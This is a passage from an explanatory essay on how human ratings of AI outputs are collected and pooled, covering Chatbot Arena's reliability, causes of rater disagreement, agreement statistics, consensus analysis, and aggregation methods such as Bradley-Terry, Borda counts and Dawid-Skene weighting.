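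Surge AI reviewed 500 votes, disagreed with 52 per cent of them, and concluded that voters reward answers that look competent over correct ones. This is a much worse result than Chiang and colleagues reported, but it is weak evidence. Surge sells ratings by its own trained workers, so it has an interest in finding that free ratings are poor. The models may also have been more evenly matched, in which case even careful judges would often disagree. A disagreement rate of about one half is roughly what we would get if either the voters or Surge's reviewers had chosen at random, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

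### Private testing on Arena

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under false names. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and that a developer could publish the best version's score and leave out the rest. Most of the study's lead researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena also has a commercial interest, because it sells testing to developers.

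One objection to private testing is that chance is likely to inflate the highest of many scores. Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model and each receives 3,000 votes. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of the 50 will on average be 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, too high. Arena makes a similar calculation and puts the advantage at about 11 points. It adds, correctly, that the advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. Pooling the original 3,000 votes with 27,000 new ones reduces an excess of 14 points to about 1.4.

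Singh and colleagues claim much larger effects from a simulation. They give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replies that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Arena, with four other models in between. Arena says that the margins of error overlap, so there is no sign of a real difference. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. But this doesn't answer the complaint that a developer can take advantage of chance by publishing only the higher score. If a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena has promised to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

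Even when two versions of a model really differ, the one with the higher rating may not be better. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, and this gap is probably too large to be luck. Arena says that any lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. That assumes the version voters like most is the best. If voters preferred it for its longer or more cheerful answers, new votes would confirm its lead, because new voters would like the same things.

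The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Arena was an experimental one, different from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and AI writer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena also said that it was changing its policies as a result. The experimental version dropped in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji.

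Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as the system can handle, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Willison found an early version of this reply disappointing because it did not address the point that interested him most, that a company can test dozens of versions privately and choose the one that scores best. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would let readers allow for this selection, but it would not show whether voters had good reasons for preferring the winning version.

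### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

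The Bradley-Terry model gives such upsets extra weight. A model's strength settles where its expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose that a model has 5,000 votes, and the formula gives it a 90 per cent chance of beating a weak opponent to which it lost. Deleting that defeat takes 0.9 from its expected wins and nothing from its actual wins, so its strength has to rise until the other votes make up the difference. With typical opponents, raising the strength by a small amount d adds about 0.2 × d expected wins per vote, so

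d = 0.9 / (0.2 × 5,000) = 0.0009

One such vote moves a score by about 0.16 points on Arena's scale, so two move it by about a third of a point. A lead of that size corresponds to an expected vote split of 50.05% to 49.95%. The finding shows that the two models were almost exactly level, not that two careless voters could have lifted a mediocre model to the top.

This sensitivity to a few votes is a problem of precision that would arise even if every vote were correct, as Huang and colleagues' sports data help to show. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top-ranked team, although the games clearly measured who could win at basketball. Removing votes at random would have far less effect than removing the two most influential ones. Arena reports ranges of ranks to show that tiny leads are uncertain, but Huang and colleagues found that even a model these ranges placed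 alone at the top could sometimes lose that position after a few votes were removed.

The ranking on MT-bench, which uses expert raters and a set of 80 prepared questions, was much more stable. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the expert raters and carefully designed questions explain this stability. The experts can't be the whole reason, because the same benchmark was also fairly stable with an AI judge, where changing the leader required removing 40 of 2,400 votes. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the models' scores are further apart.

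Huang and colleagues recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are and filter out prompts that do little to distinguish models. They note that poems and film recommendations are common topics on Arena, and that top models may be hard to tell apart on such subjective requests. Dropping those prompts would probably make the ranking more stable. But people ask chatbots for poems, so a ranking that leaves them out covers less of what visitors came to judge.

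## What disagreement between raters shows

Leaving out the prompts on which people disagree makes a ranking steadier, but it discards anything the developer could have learned from the disagreement. In the vote on answers A and B, 38 of the 100 raters chose B. They may have made a mistake, read the question differently from the other 62, or judged by a different standard. Or perhaps both answers were acceptable and the raters had to pick one.

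### Telling the causes apart

The vote count is the same in all four cases, but each cause should leave other traces.

| Why 38 people chose B | What a developer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| They made a mistake | An expert check shows that B is worse, and many of them change their minds when they see why |
| They read the question differently | Their reasons answer a different question, and the split shrinks when the developer rewords it |
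| They have a different standard | They choose B again next week, their reasons fit the question, and they tend to side with each other on other comparisons |
| Both answers are acceptable | Most raters accept both when the developer asks about each one separately |

No single check can establish why raters disagree. Someone with a false belief about a medicine will give the same wrong vote every week, so a consistent answer doesn't necessarily reflect a standard. Causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts them into features of the text, the task and the rater, and notes that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous wording differently.

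On the satisfaction view, many disagreements between raters should come from different standards. Relativists expect the same pattern of votes, so none of these checks can decide between the two views. Objectivists expect one side to be mistaken whenever all the raters answered the same question and one output is better. A disagreement that persists after careful raters agree on all the facts is hard for them to explain, unless it is only about how to weigh one merit against another.

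### What raters of AI outputs disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that developers use for training. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Leaving aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted what seemed to divide the raters, allowing for several causes per pair.

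| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, not their errors. That may be right, but they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. When one answer is longer, length is an obvious explanation for the disagreement, but some raters may have preferred the shorter answer because it was more accurate. A rater who mistakes padding for thoroughness has made an error, at least on the objectivist view, but Zhang and colleagues would count that error as a disagreement over length.

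The finding still matters for training. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the two datasets, the models scored one answer above the other by about as much on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with a statistic that allows for luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

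kappa = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Suppose two raters each accept 90 per cent of answers. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 85 per cent of the time, kappa is only 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models labelling themes in songs. For one theme, the raw agreement between two models looked fairly high, but kappa was 0.34. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to larger groups of raters who haven't all rated everything.

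Raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagreed, because all four causes lower it.

Repeat ratings can help show whether raters disagree because they are careless or because they have different standards. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two AI outputs were in form and in meaning, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 18 of 24 repeats for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. But agreement between people was much lower for meaning (an alpha of 0.33) than for form (0.61). If carelessness were the main cause, people should have contradicted themselves more often about meaning. They seem instead to have had different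 ideas of what counts as the same meaning. With only 24 repeats, the result is only suggestive. Most of the differences between people were also small, with scores for meaning within one point of each other 82 per cent of the time.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that people have valid reasons for, as opposed to misreadings and stray clicks. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe how researchers first treated all disagreement as noise to remove, then began to use some of it as a signal to improve their models. Xu and colleagues propose preserving human label variation as an end in itself (in German, a *Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the variety of human values. Their argument doesn't extend to errors, such as a vote for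 the wrong dose of a medicine, so developers have to separate errors from legitimate variation first, which Xu and colleagues accept is difficult in practice.

One method is to ask people to judge their own reasons later. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and said which made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reasons for it.

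More than a third of the sentence pairs had at least one such error. Removing the errors raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so both mistakes and legitimate variation were common. Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. This second rise is less informative, because removing labels that other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement.

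People's second thoughts are not always better than their first. One text gave a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and an annotator labeled this as contradicting a price of up to $5. The annotator later withdrew the label, although two of the other three annotators thought it made sense.

Suppose the raters who chose B in the vote on A and B then read the other raters' reasons. A developer could treat the votes for B that they withdrew as mistakes, and the votes they kept as evidence that those raters were using a different standard.

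*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tested language models on Arab culture and had three people score how culturally appropriate each answer was. Each of the 50 most disputed cases had both a score of 1 and a score of 5, and in almost all of them both raters gave a coherent reason. Most often, one wanted the answer to take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance and the other wanted an even-handed account. These reasons suggest that the raters had different standards, or understood "appropriate" differently, though this probably isn't typical of milder disagreements. The researchers counted a score as an error only if the rater's own reason failed to support it, so a well-argued mistake would not have been counted.

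### Hateful or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. In the test set, raters disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these, or 42.6 per cent, every rater chose either offensive or hateful, and they disagreed only over which. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

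The highlighted words give some support to this interpretation. For each pair of raters, the researchers divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that either had. This overlap averaged 0.59 among pairs who chose different labels, about the same as the 0.57 among pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. So raters who disagreed had mostly noticed the same things, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation. The overlap doesn't rule out that a rater misunderstood the definition of "hateful", since that person would highlight the same words too.

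The 42.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence. Raters in the study disagreed significantly more often about posts labelled offensive (68 per cent) than about hateful ones (51 per cent) or normal ones (36 per cent). But "offensive" is the middle category, so a rater who is slightly too harsh can label an offensive post hateful, and one who is slightly too lenient can label it normal. Random slips could produce a similar pattern. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that, with three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, they can't distinguish a real difference in thresholds from one person's misreading.

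They also trained three versions of a small language model to label the posts. Each matched the majority label about 80 per cent of the time when raters had agreed, but only 55 to 58 per cent of the time when they hadn't, even if the model had learned from each rater separately. A model that had perfectly learned the minority's standard would therefore have scored badly. More worryingly, the version trained on majority labels, which didn't show how divided raters were, was the most confident when it was wrong about the disputed line between hateful and offensive posts.

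### Whether one answer key explains the votes

Anthropologists have a test for whether people share a standard when nobody knows the right answers. Cultural consensus analysis, which Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986, starts from how often each pair of people agree across many questions. If everyone is drawing on one answer key, two people who know it well should agree often, and two who know it badly should agree little more than chance would predict. In the simplest version,

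agreement between two people (corrected for chance) = competence of the first × competence of the second

Competence here means how closely someone follows the shared answer key. Two people's expected agreement is the product of their competences, so people with competences of 0.9 and 0.5 should have an agreement of 0.45. Researchers check whether this pattern accounts for the whole table of agreements by comparing eigenvalues, which measure how much each pattern explains. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Researchers then estimate the key, giving more weight to people with higher competence.

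*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* lists three assumptions: the group shares one truth, people answer independently, and all the questions are about the same topic. A ratio below 3 to 1 suggests that the group has more than one "correct" answer key.

Suppose our 100 raters judge enough pairs of answers that chance plays no part, and each has a competence of 0.7 at following a standard.

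| Standards among the raters | Ratio of the first two eigenvalues | Competence scores on the first pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 share one | 97 | 0.7 for everyone |
| 62 share one, 38 share an unrelated one | 1.6 | 0.7 for the 62, 0 for the 38 |
| 62 share one, 38 share its exact opposite | 97 | 0.7 for the 62, -0.7 for the 38 |

The two groups in the bottom row want opposite things, but the row still passes the 3-to-1 test easily because a single pattern, such as long versus short answers, explains all the votes. The division shows only in the negative scores. *Physician professionalism*, a study of what different generations expect of doctors, therefore treated negative scores as a sign of subgroups and required them to stay below 5 per cent.

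*Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* found a ratio of 7.73 and a median competence of 0.62, which suggests that people largely agreed on what these words mean. The researchers then removed eight participants who scored below 0.30. That makes sense for estimating the common meaning, but a developer who did the same with raters would discard the people whose standards differed most.

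No published work seems to apply the method to human ratings of AI outputs. The closest study, *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026), compares ten language models' answers to the World Values Survey with people's answers in ten countries. On corruption, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with each other more strongly than people did. The competence scoring drops the minus sign, so a respondent who reversed the shared key would count as competent. Anyone who uses it for ratings should keep the sign.

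Passing the test shows that raters share a standard, but it can't show that the standard is good. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that high competence means a rater's answers are close to the majority's, not that the rater knows more. If confident wording impresses most raters, the estimated answer key will reward it, and raters who check facts will look incompetent.

### Shared and private taste

A second test divides the variation in people's scores into the part they share and the part that is personal. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and to rate them all again a week later. Half of the women judged by their own taste, with these results:

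| Source of variation in the scores | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Some items please people more in general | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| A person likes a particular item more or less than others do | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people give higher scores to everything | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Unexplained | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The first row measures shared taste and the second measures private taste. The private share, which is the second figure divided by the sum of the two, is 74 per cent for artworks and 36 per cent for faces. These shares rise to 79 and 44 per cent if private taste includes how generously each rater scores overall. The second session, a week later, was needed to distinguish private taste from slips, because only taste should make an unusual score reappear.

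The same data show how misleading a reliable average can be. Two women's ratings of the artworks had an average correlation of only about 0.2, yet Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.92. With n raters and an average correlation r, it is roughly

nr / (1 + (n - 1)r)

With about 47 women in each group, this gives 0.92. Another group of similar size would produce nearly the same average scores, but the average is a poor predictor of what any one woman likes.

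The other half of the women rated each item as they thought people in general would. The private share fell only to 68 per cent for artworks and 27 per cent for faces. So telling raters to judge for a typical user may not remove much of their own taste, especially when they have no clear idea what others like.

Raters may give different weight to the same merits, or they may want opposite things, and the size of the private share doesn't show which. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, separates the two across ten datasets with about 20,000 raters. Differences in weight were enough to explain ratings of faces. In one sample, 28 per cent of people rating artworks leaned the opposite way from the group as a whole on whether art should be abstract or figurative. Far fewer did so when other people rated the same works, so the result depends on who the raters are.

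Two raters, Ana and Ben, might disagree because they weight friendliness and thoroughness differently, though they value both. They would both still welcome an answer that was friendlier and more thorough. But if Ana liked jokes and Ben couldn't stand them, no change to the jokes would please them both.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied this kind of analysis to essay marking and found that two human markers scoring two tasks gave more dependable results than two AI markers (0.81 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). Nobody seems to have published the same analysis of human ratings of AI outputs. It would require people to score many outputs twice. Calling the disagreement that persisted across both scorings "private taste" would be risky, because a rater who misunderstood the same piece of code both times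 would also add to it.

### More than one acceptable answer

People asked to choose between two answers can appear to disagree even when they would accept either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking people to accept or reject each answer separately. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 questions about local life, with three answers per question and three people judging each set. For 85 questions (79 per cent), more than one answer was accepted by at least two of the three people. A developer who kept only the most popular answer to each of those questions would have discarded others that a majority also accepted.

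The study opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia itself was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be right, depending on how one reads the question.

The 79 per cent figure is about what random acceptance would produce. People accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people accepted most of what they read, but not that their choices reflected distinct cultural outlooks. Their written reasons are better evidence of such outlooks. When someone asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed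 moral principle against career obligations. But Chua and colleagues present such cases only as illustrations.

Asking raters whether they would also accept the answer they didn't choose is still useful. Giving everyone answers like A does little harm to the 38 people who chose B if most of them also find A acceptable, but a great deal if they would reject it.

### What each role allows a designer to do

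How a developer should handle disagreement depends on why it asked the raters as well as on why they disagree. Coyne argues that the three roles he describes call for different raters, and that agreement is a sign of success only when raters are asked to extend the designers' judgment or give evidence about a fact.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would |
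| Giving evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well |
| Exercising authority | A random, representative group of the public |

When raters are hired to apply the designers' standard, the designers may overrule any rater who disagrees with them. If the designers preferred answer A, 38 votes for answer B would be a sign that the raters' training or instructions had failed. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits this case. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

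Raters who give evidence deserve more deference. Coyne says designers would be irrational to ignore that evidence, which implies that they can set a verdict aside only when they have better evidence. A designer who has run A's program and watched it delete photographs has better evidence. But if raters were asked what a community finds offensive, a designer who disagrees with the community has no reason to change the result.

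Raters with authority can settle a question without claiming to have found the right answer. Within limits, designers should follow their decision even if they disagree with it. Coyne thinks a group gets this authority from being representative and from the designers' consent. One objection is that the company writes the questions and can dismiss the group at any time. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies that act independently of them. However, the law often protects those agencies from the government that created them, and a company's panel of raters usually has no such protection.

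If a company recruits a representative group of raters and then removes those who disagree with its staff, the group is no longer representative, which can defeat the purpose of collecting ratings. If the company then tells the public that ordinary people made the decision, it shifts responsibility for a choice that was largely its own.

Coyne recommends dividing a rating into parts and choosing the raters' role in each. Raters would give evidence about whether a dose is correct and about what people find offensive, decide how a model should handle political controversies, and follow the designers on tone. He would leave tone to the designers because he thinks no objective fact settles it and because the company owns the product. Hume would have said that some faults of style are objective, and users have an interest in how a model speaks to them even though they don't own it. Coyne leaves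 open how much each part should count towards the final score, and says the designers must again decide whose judgment should settle that.

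## Methods of pooling ratings when raters disagree

After deciding whose judgment should count, a developer still has to combine conflicting ratings into a training signal. There are several ways to do this, and each makes sense only under certain assumptions about what quality is.

### Votes and strength of preference

Suppose each of the 62 raters who chose answer A gains 1 point of satisfaction from having A instead of B, and each of the 38 who chose B gains 5 points from having B instead of A. No rater has made a mistake. A wins the vote, but B gives its supporters 190 points in total, 128 more than the 62 that A gives its own. So an output's win rate, the share of votes it wins, need not measure even satisfaction.

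Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a hypothetical example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about other topics than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users are slightly better off, but a few no longer learn how they could afford college.

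One objection is that nobody can compare satisfaction between people, so it makes no sense to say that Ben's gain is five times Ana's. If so, the example fails, because there are no satisfaction totals to compare. But then a developer can't claim that a pooled rating measures overall satisfaction either. It only counts how many people preferred each answer.

### Majority vote, averages and keeping every rating

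A developer who uses majority vote records only which answer won, so a split of 62 to 38 looks the same as a unanimous vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems learned from labels of this kind. The method is reasonable if one answer is correct and raters find it more often than not, as the jury theorems require, or if the developer thinks the majority is entitled to decide. But a minority that makes up 38 per cent of raters and always votes together could lose every comparison, and the training data would not show that it existed.

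Averaging requires scores instead of choices. If the raters' scores reflect the gains in the example, B's average is 1.28 points higher than A's, which matches the ranking by total satisfaction. This works only if a point means the same to every rater. A developer might correct for generous and strict raters by rescaling each person's scores so that their least favourite answer gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. With only two answers, rescaling makes every gap 1 point, and A wins by 62 to 38 again. If each rater scores many answers, the rescaled scores keep some information about how strongly the rater prefers one answer to another.

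An average also doesn't show how much raters disagree. Halpern and colleagues compare an output worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest. Both average 2 points. A developer who wants to spread satisfaction evenly could multiply people's scores instead of adding them, and would then prefer the first output, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

The third option is to keep every rating, either as a separate training example or by recording that 62 per cent of raters chose A. This preserves the minority's votes, along with any careless ones. But a standard reward model can use little of this information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula can represent disagreement only by moving the two outputs' strengths closer together, so it can't distinguish raters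 who are deeply divided from raters who hardly care.

### An experiment with five methods

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 responses that a model without safety filters wrote to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, which the instructions defined as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. Across toxicity and four other qualities, raters disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

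The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and trained seven small open models on each. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change in score compared with the same models without this training.

| Method | What the training set contains | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
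| Keeping all ratings | Every rating as a separate example | -0.242 |
| Averaging | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | -0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | -0.158 |
| Random choice | One rater's rating | -0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that all raters scored the same | -0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but their training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating left about 5,500 to train on, while requiring full consensus left only about 15 per cent of the responses, or roughly 260. Training on so few examples would probably change the models less even if all disagreement were noise.

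The result for averaging is better evidence, because averaging used one label per response, as majority vote and random choice did, and still performed almost as well as keeping every rating. An average retains some information that a majority vote discards. If two raters give a response 1 and a third gives it 5, the majority label is 1 but the rounded average is 2. Majority vote may have barely beaten random choice because three raters with five options can easily give three different ratings, in which case the label is picked at random. With 100 raters and two options, the gap between majority vote and the other methods could be very different.

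Lower toxicity is at most one part of quality. A model that refused every request would have a toxicity score close to 0 but help nobody, and the comparison of the five methods didn't measure helpfulness. On a test of general knowledge, no method did best across all seven models.

The toxicity scores also don't show that keeping every rating serves minorities better. One AI judge gave all the scores, using a single standard. Its scores matched those of human experts about 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 responses. If some raters thought blunt answers were fine, a model that learned to avoid bluntness would move away from their standard and still get a better score. To find out whether minorities benefit, researchers would have to show the new responses to the people whose ratings a majority vote discards.

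### Why a single reward behaves like a Borda count

Most developers who keep every rating still fit one reward model to all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a model ranks outputs by their Borda count when ratings depend on something missing from its data, such as who the rater is. An output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other outputs.

To see how this differs from a majority vote, suppose there is a third output, C, which is B with a few spelling mistakes. Everyone ranks C just below B, so 62 raters have the order A, B, C, and 38 have the order B, C, A.

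| Output | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| B | 38% | | 100% | 69% |
| C | 38% | 0% | | 19% |

A beats both of the others head to head, but B has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to C. If the developer collects equal numbers of ratings for each pair, B's Bradley-Terry score is about 0.2 higher than A's. Before the developer added C, A's score was 0.49 higher than B's, and no rater has since changed their mind about A and B.

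The ranking changes because the calculation adjusts the strengths until each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. It has only one strength per output, so it can't also match the result for every pair. To account for B's large margin over C, it predicts that only 45 per cent of raters would choose A over B, although 62 per cent do.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore argues that fitting a reward model always applies some rule for making collective decisions, so it is never a neutral calculation. A small step in preparing the data can change the rule. For example, a developer who first reduced each pair to its majority winner would in effect rank outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A would come first.

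The Borda ranking has some merit because, according to Halpern and colleagues, it favours outputs that are widely acceptable over those with narrower support. In the example, nobody ranks B last, while 38 people rank A last. Critics reply that the rule rewards bland answers at the expense of distinctive ones.

A more serious fault is that the result depends on which other answers are in the set. If C had been a misspelt copy of A, A would have had a Borda count of 81 per cent and won easily. This could easily happen in practice, because language models often generate many versions of the same answer. Developers can give less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but they have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

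The rule also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 62 people who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 38 per cent and A would come first. Coordinating such lies is hard when each rater sees only a few pairs and doesn't know the other raters, but a group of users who wanted to influence a public model might manage it.

The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real reward models have to generalise from some outputs to others, which can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, the fitted scores can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

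### How far pooling can fall short of average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much satisfaction people can lose through this kind of pooling. They divide the highest average satisfaction any model could provide by the average the trained model provides, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. In the example of A and B, if each rater gets nothing from the answer she likes less, A provides 0.62 points per person and B provides 1.9, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 3.1.

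Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's satisfaction with an output lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose with some randomness. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the shared strength is replaced by each person's own satisfaction multiplied by η, a number that describes how reliably people choose the output they like more. The randomness helps the developer, because people are more likely to choose against their preference when they hardly care. In the example, if 5 points count as a full unit of satisfaction and η is 5, a rater with a 1-point preference for A chooses it 73 per cent of the time, while a rater with a 5-point preference for B chooses it 99 per cent of the time. A gets about 46 of the 100 votes, and B wins. When people choose without error, as in the original example, their votes don't show how much they care.

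Even with this randomness, votes reveal strength imperfectly. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(-η)) / (1 - exp(-η))

| η | Chance of choosing the better-liked output when the gap is 0.2 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 |

For any method, then, there are some situations with η at 5 in which a different model would make people about two and a half times as satisfied. Ordinary RLHF can do worse. Without the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about η when η is large, which is twice the minimum. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unbounded if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently.

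An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of outputs such that raters wouldn't, on average, prefer any other mix, instead of computing a single reward. If most raters prefer one output to each of the others, the model always produces that one. But even when every rater is consistent, most may prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A. The model then produces each of the three some of the time.

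These are worst cases, and they don't show how much satisfaction real systems lose. A good worst-case guarantee also doesn't solve every problem, since Nash learning would still choose A if error-free votes split 62 to 38. The developer needs more information about what people want, but may not need much more. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of rater there are and how common each kind is. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

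Gölz and colleagues think their results also apply to Arena, because it fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from visitors with different tastes and tasks. The AI model ranked first may not be the one that satisfies visitors most on average.

### Estimating which raters are right

Distortion treats quality as average satisfaction. An objectivist wants to find the better answer even if most raters missed it, and statisticians have developed methods for that. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published one for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients differently. For pairwise ratings, it works like this:

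1. Take the majority's choice in each comparison as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's skill by counting how often her votes match these guesses.
3. Revise the guesses, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated skill.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 - p)). Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets 2.2, and two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time get 0.4 each, so the first person outvotes the other two. With these weights, the pooled answer is right 90 per cent of the time, up from 79 per cent under a simple majority.

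The method assumes that every comparison has one right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. When raters share a mistake, the method can entrench it. Suppose that 80 raters judge programs by their explanations, 20 raters run the programs, and the worse program has the better explanation in 30 per cent of comparisons. The 20 are always right, and the 80 are right 70 per cent of the time. But the method's first guesses at the right answers match the majority's choices, so it estimates that the 80 are always right and the 20 are right 70 per cent of the time. It then gives less weight to the raters who ran the programs. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm these estimates. Developers can avoid this by including some comparisons whose answers they already know, such as ones involving programs with planted bugs.

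If raters differ only in their standards, their estimated skill measures how close they are to the most common standard. Weighting ratings by that estimate would then give a minority even less influence than a plain vote would.

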